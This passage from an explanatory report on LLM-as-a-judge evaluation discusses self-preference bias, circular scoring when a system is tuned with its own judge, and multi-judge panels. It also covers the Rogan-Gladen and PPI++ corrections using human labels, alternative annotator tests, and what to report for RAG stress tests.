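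In Choi's test, where the judge had reference answers, the Qwen family's advantage was −0.1 or −0.8 points, depending on the outside judge. Here it was 7.6 points. The reference answers may have reduced family bias, but the models and tasks also differed.

### Building a system with the model that grades it

A developer can create a similar advantage by using the judge's model inside the system, for example to choose among draft answers. *LLM-Based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) argues that this makes the evaluation circular. If a search system orders its results by a model's grades, the same model will give it a near-perfect score, whether or not people would agree.

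The same thing can happen with answers. Suppose a reader's drafts are right 70% of the time, and the system keeps writing new drafts until the judge accepts one. If the judge passes 98% of right drafts and 18% of wrong ones, the share of accepted drafts that are right is:

0.98 × 0.70 / (0.98 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.30) ≈ 93%

If the judge gives the same verdict each time, it will pass 100% of these answers in the final test. A rival system that is right 95% of the time but doesn't use the judge would score only 94%, so the worse system would win.

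Filtering raised accuracy from 70% to 93%, so the improvement may be real. But, as in the search experiment Dietz and colleagues describe, better results don't make the judge's score accurate.

Another reply is that a filter and a final judge that share a model can still reach different verdicts. A final judge with a reference answer has information that the system lacked, so it can reject mistakes that the filter let through. Choi's results support this in a mild case, where the judge's model wrote the answers but didn't select them using the judge's prompt. They don't cover systems that select answers with that prompt or are deliberately trained against a judge.

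### Judges from several makers

The usual remedy is to average verdicts from judges made by different companies. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, a benchmark launched in December 2024, tests whether long answers follow from a supplied document. Its original version averaged the verdicts of one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A second version, released in December 2025, used newer judges.

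Averaging scores from several judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Suppose each of three judges adds 6 points to the score of its own maker's system. Each of those systems then gains 2 points on average. The comparison among the three is fair, but a system from a fourth maker is 2 points behind only because of the judges' bias. If the judges' biases differ in size, even the first three systems gain different amounts. Adding or replacing a judge can therefore change the ranking even if the systems stay the same.

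Awuni and colleagues measured how often the choice of judges affects the result. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Family bias was not the only cause. A panel of only Gemma judges differed from the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, mainly because Gemma tended to pick whichever answer came first.

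Removing each system's own-family judge from the panel means that different systems face different judges, which may not be equally strict. Suppose one judge is 9 points stricter than the other two. It no longer grades its own maker's system, but it still lowers the average score of each of the others by 4.5 points, more than the 2 points that the panel was meant to remove. The evaluator would first have to correct for strictness, using answers that all the judges have graded.

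It is simpler to use judges from companies with no system in the test, as Choi and colleagues did for their check. This removes any direct advantage for a judge's own maker, but the judges can still make the same mistakes as each other. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on this problem, Kohli's *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

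## Correcting and reporting judge scores

A judge's scores are usable even if every other available judge makes the same mistakes, as long as the evaluator measures how often the judge is wrong. People grade a sample of the answers to measure this, and a formula uses the result to estimate the pass rate they would have given to all the answers.

### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

The procedure has five steps:

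1. Draw a random sample of answers from every condition, including the clean run.
2. Have people label each answer right or wrong without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. For each condition, calculate the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails).
4. Use these to correct the judge's pass rate in that condition.
5. Report the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

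The human labels used to measure a judge's accuracy must be new, because a judge will look more accurate than it is on the labels that shaped its prompt. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends refining the prompt until the judge's verdicts match human labels, then testing the judge on new inputs.

Let θ be the true pass rate. In these terms, the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate becomes:

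Observed pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. It passes 80% of answers in the clean run and 60% in a run with false documents:

| Condition | Judge passes | Specificity | Corrected pass rate |
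|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 0.70 | 76.9% |
| False documents, same error rates | 60% | 0.70 | 46.2% |
| False documents, more lenient judge | 60% | 0.50 | 22.2% |

If the judge's error rates stay the same under stress, the 20-point fall in its scores corresponds to a true drop of 31 points. If its specificity instead falls to 0.50, perhaps because the documents support the false answers, the true drop is 55 points. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to measure the error rates separately in each condition.

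An impossible result is a warning that the error rates are wrong. A judge with a specificity of 0.70 should pass about 30% of answers even if every one is false. If it passes only 25%, the formula gives a true pass rate of −8%.

### How many labels the correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the judge's scores and the human labels. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is:

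SE = (1 / J) × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ]

Here p is the judge's pass rate on n answers, q₁ is its sensitivity on m₁ answers that people labelled right, and q₀ is its specificity on m₀ answers they labelled wrong. Youden's index, J, is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by J multiplies every other source of error by about 1.5 when J is 0.65 and 2.2 when J is 0.45.

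In one example, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. That figure is a poor general guide because the interval in the example is shortened by its lower limit of zero. The judge has a specificity of 0.70 and passes 30% of answers, which corrects to a true pass rate of zero. With the same judge and a true pass rate of 50%, the formula requires about 640 labels. When Lee and colleagues tested the method on people's preferences between chatbots, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide but contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

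The clean run can be the hardest to label, because it has few wrong answers. If 95% of its answers are right, 200 labeled answers will include about 10 wrong ones. If a judge marks seven of those 10 as wrong, its specificity could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.93.

An evaluator could also ignore the judge and report the share of labelled answers that people passed. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is more precise than this. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 0.85, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. At 0.90, the correction is more precise only for true pass rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot preferences met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini met it.

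### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence of the pass rate, and adjusts that evidence with the judge's scores. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is:

θ = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

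Suppose people pass 44% of 200 labelled answers. The judge passes 57% of the same answers and 60% of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled ones were slightly harder than average. With λ at 0.6, the estimated pass rate is 44 + 0.6 × (60 − 57) = 45.8%.

PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the human pass rate. PPI++ therefore avoids the large errors that come from dividing by a small J.

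The difference is substantial for the judge in the example above. Suppose it grades 1,000 answers in each condition by itself and people label another 200, with the same error rates in both conditions:

| Method | Clean, 95% interval | False documents, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 76.9% ± 5.8 | 46.2% ± 6.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 76.9% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 9.1 |
| PPI++ | 76.9% ± 4.6 | 46.2% ± 5.5 |

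The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. With PPI++, the 31-point drop has an interval of about 24 to 38 points. To get the same precision without the judge, the evaluator would need roughly 320 human labels per condition instead of 200.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it still works when the labelled answers have a different true pass rate from the test answers. If the evaluator labels only the clean run, where the judge's score is 3.1 points too high, the original version of prediction-powered inference (with λ fixed at 1) subtracts the same 3.1 points from the stressed score. This gives 56.9%, although the true figure is 46.2%.

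That advantage matters less in a stress test, because the Rogan-Gladen correction also fails if the judge's error rates change between conditions. Once the evaluator has random samples from every condition, PPI++ is usually the better choice.

### When error rates don't carry over

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly borrowed error rates can mislead. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate:

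| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison worse than leaving them uncorrected, and the resulting confidence interval clearly favored the wrong model. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead. When J is as close to zero as Gemma's, no formula can recover much from the judge's verdicts.

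Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference in J between models. A large difference rules out correcting the models' scores with shared error rates, but a small one doesn't make that correction safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

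The risk is the same in a stress test if the evaluator applies the clean run's error rates to a run with false documents.

Modelling a judge's error rates can still work well when those rates are stable. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a method that estimates those rates from five human-labelled datasets. The method's largest error was 1.2%, about half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

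### Whether a judge can replace a human grader

The corrections treat human labels as the truth, even though people also make mistakes. The alternative annotator test instead checks whether the judge grades as well as one of the people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends at least three human graders and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the judge agrees with more of the remaining graders on each answer. Whichever agrees with more gets credit for that answer, and both get credit for a tie. The judge wins against that person if its share of credited answers is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.2 for experts. The judge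 passes if it wins against at least half of the people, after an adjustment for running several tests.

Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the judge does better than one grader on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. The judge then does at least as well as the grader on 88% of answers, and the grader does at least as well as the judge on 92%. With the expert margin of 0.2, the judge clearly wins. With the crowd-worker margin of 0.1, it does not (p ≈ 0.09), because 100 answers are too few to rule out that it is more than 10 points behind. Since the result depends heavily on the margin, evaluators should choose it before seeing the data.

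On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompting. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old. On SummEval, a set of graded news summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency. Consistency, which measures whether the article supports the summary, is the criterion closest to groundedness.

The original test requires the same people to grade every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must stay above 0.56. The calculation also has to allow for sampling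 error.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of 201 combinations with one standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One set of images had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

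When people disagree strongly, a judge is unlikely to pass the original version. The newer version's allowance grows with disagreement, and in simulations a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the newer version only when agreement is at least 0.2.

Both tests require evidence that the judge is good enough. DeShong and colleagues propose a weaker rule, which keeps a judge if its agreement with experts cannot be distinguished from the experts' agreement with one another. A poor judge could satisfy this rule because the sample was small.

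A judge can pass any of these tests and still give an inaccurate pass rate. It can agree with people as well as another person would but be too lenient in one condition. Running the test in four conditions would also take 1,200 labels if three graders each labeled 100 answers per condition. If the budget is limited, using labels to correct the score is more useful to a stress test than using them to test the judge.

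### Repeated runs and false alarms

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, found that running the same judge several times can reduce false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used judges to check its products for problems such as false claims, unsafe advice and excessive praise. In 2.5 million evaluations over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures, 94% of which a second model did not confirm.

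The team chose a judge model for each type of failure and rewrote the grading instructions so that judges would fail an answer only for clear and serious problems. It also had many of the judges grade each answer up to five times, flagging it only if it failed every time. Grading stops once an answer passes, so most answers still need only one call.

| On 2,482 artificial test cases | Before | After |
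|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The final judges also caught all 570 severe failures that the team wrote as a check. False alarms fell too much to doubt the improvement, but the exact precision figures are not directly comparable. People reviewed all 88 later flags by hand, while fixed rules dismissed many of the earlier ones and may have dismissed some real failures. The team also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, so they may do worse on new ones. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the stricter rules now miss.

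The study can't show how much the repeated runs contributed. The factual-accuracy judge used only one run, yet its flag rate fell from 1.93% to 0.04% after changes to its model and instructions.

A unanimous rule suits a company that wants its staff to read only serious cases, but it can distort the failure rate. Suppose each run fails 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and 20% of answers are wrong. A single run happens to give the correct failure rate of 20%, because its two kinds of error cancel out. If the runs were independent, a unanimous panel of three would fail only 51% of wrong answers and almost no right ones, giving a failure rate of 10%. Runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the change would be smaller in practice. An evaluator can still use such a panel, but has to measure the error rates of the panel as a whole.

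Evaluators should also record the judge's exact version. When a supplier upgraded one of MagicSchool's judge models, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers hadn't become worse.

### Google's guidance on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

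- Give the judge the same answer several times and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest ambiguous instructions.
- Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
- Use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by having at least two different models grade the same answers.

The advice on chance agreement has strong support. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than Cohen's kappa on MT-Bench.

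Tiwari's results showed that stable scores are weaker evidence, and *The Stability Trap* (2026) adds that consistent verdicts can hide fragile reasoning. To account for errors that judges share, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

All three checks help an evaluator choose a judge, but none of them corrects the final score.

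### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for judge-based results covers the correction and its uncertainty. Adapted to a RAG stress test, a report should state:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and whether it saw the documents, a reference answer or both
- the number of answers in each condition, including refusals and answers that received no score
- how many answers people labelled in each condition, how the evaluator selected them, whether the graders saw the judge's verdicts, and how often the graders agreed
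- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J in each condition, with confidence intervals
- the raw and corrected pass rates, and the correction method
- the drop from the clean run, with a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from the human labels and keeps answers to the same question paired
- any condition where J is too low, or the wrong answers too few, to support a firm conclusion
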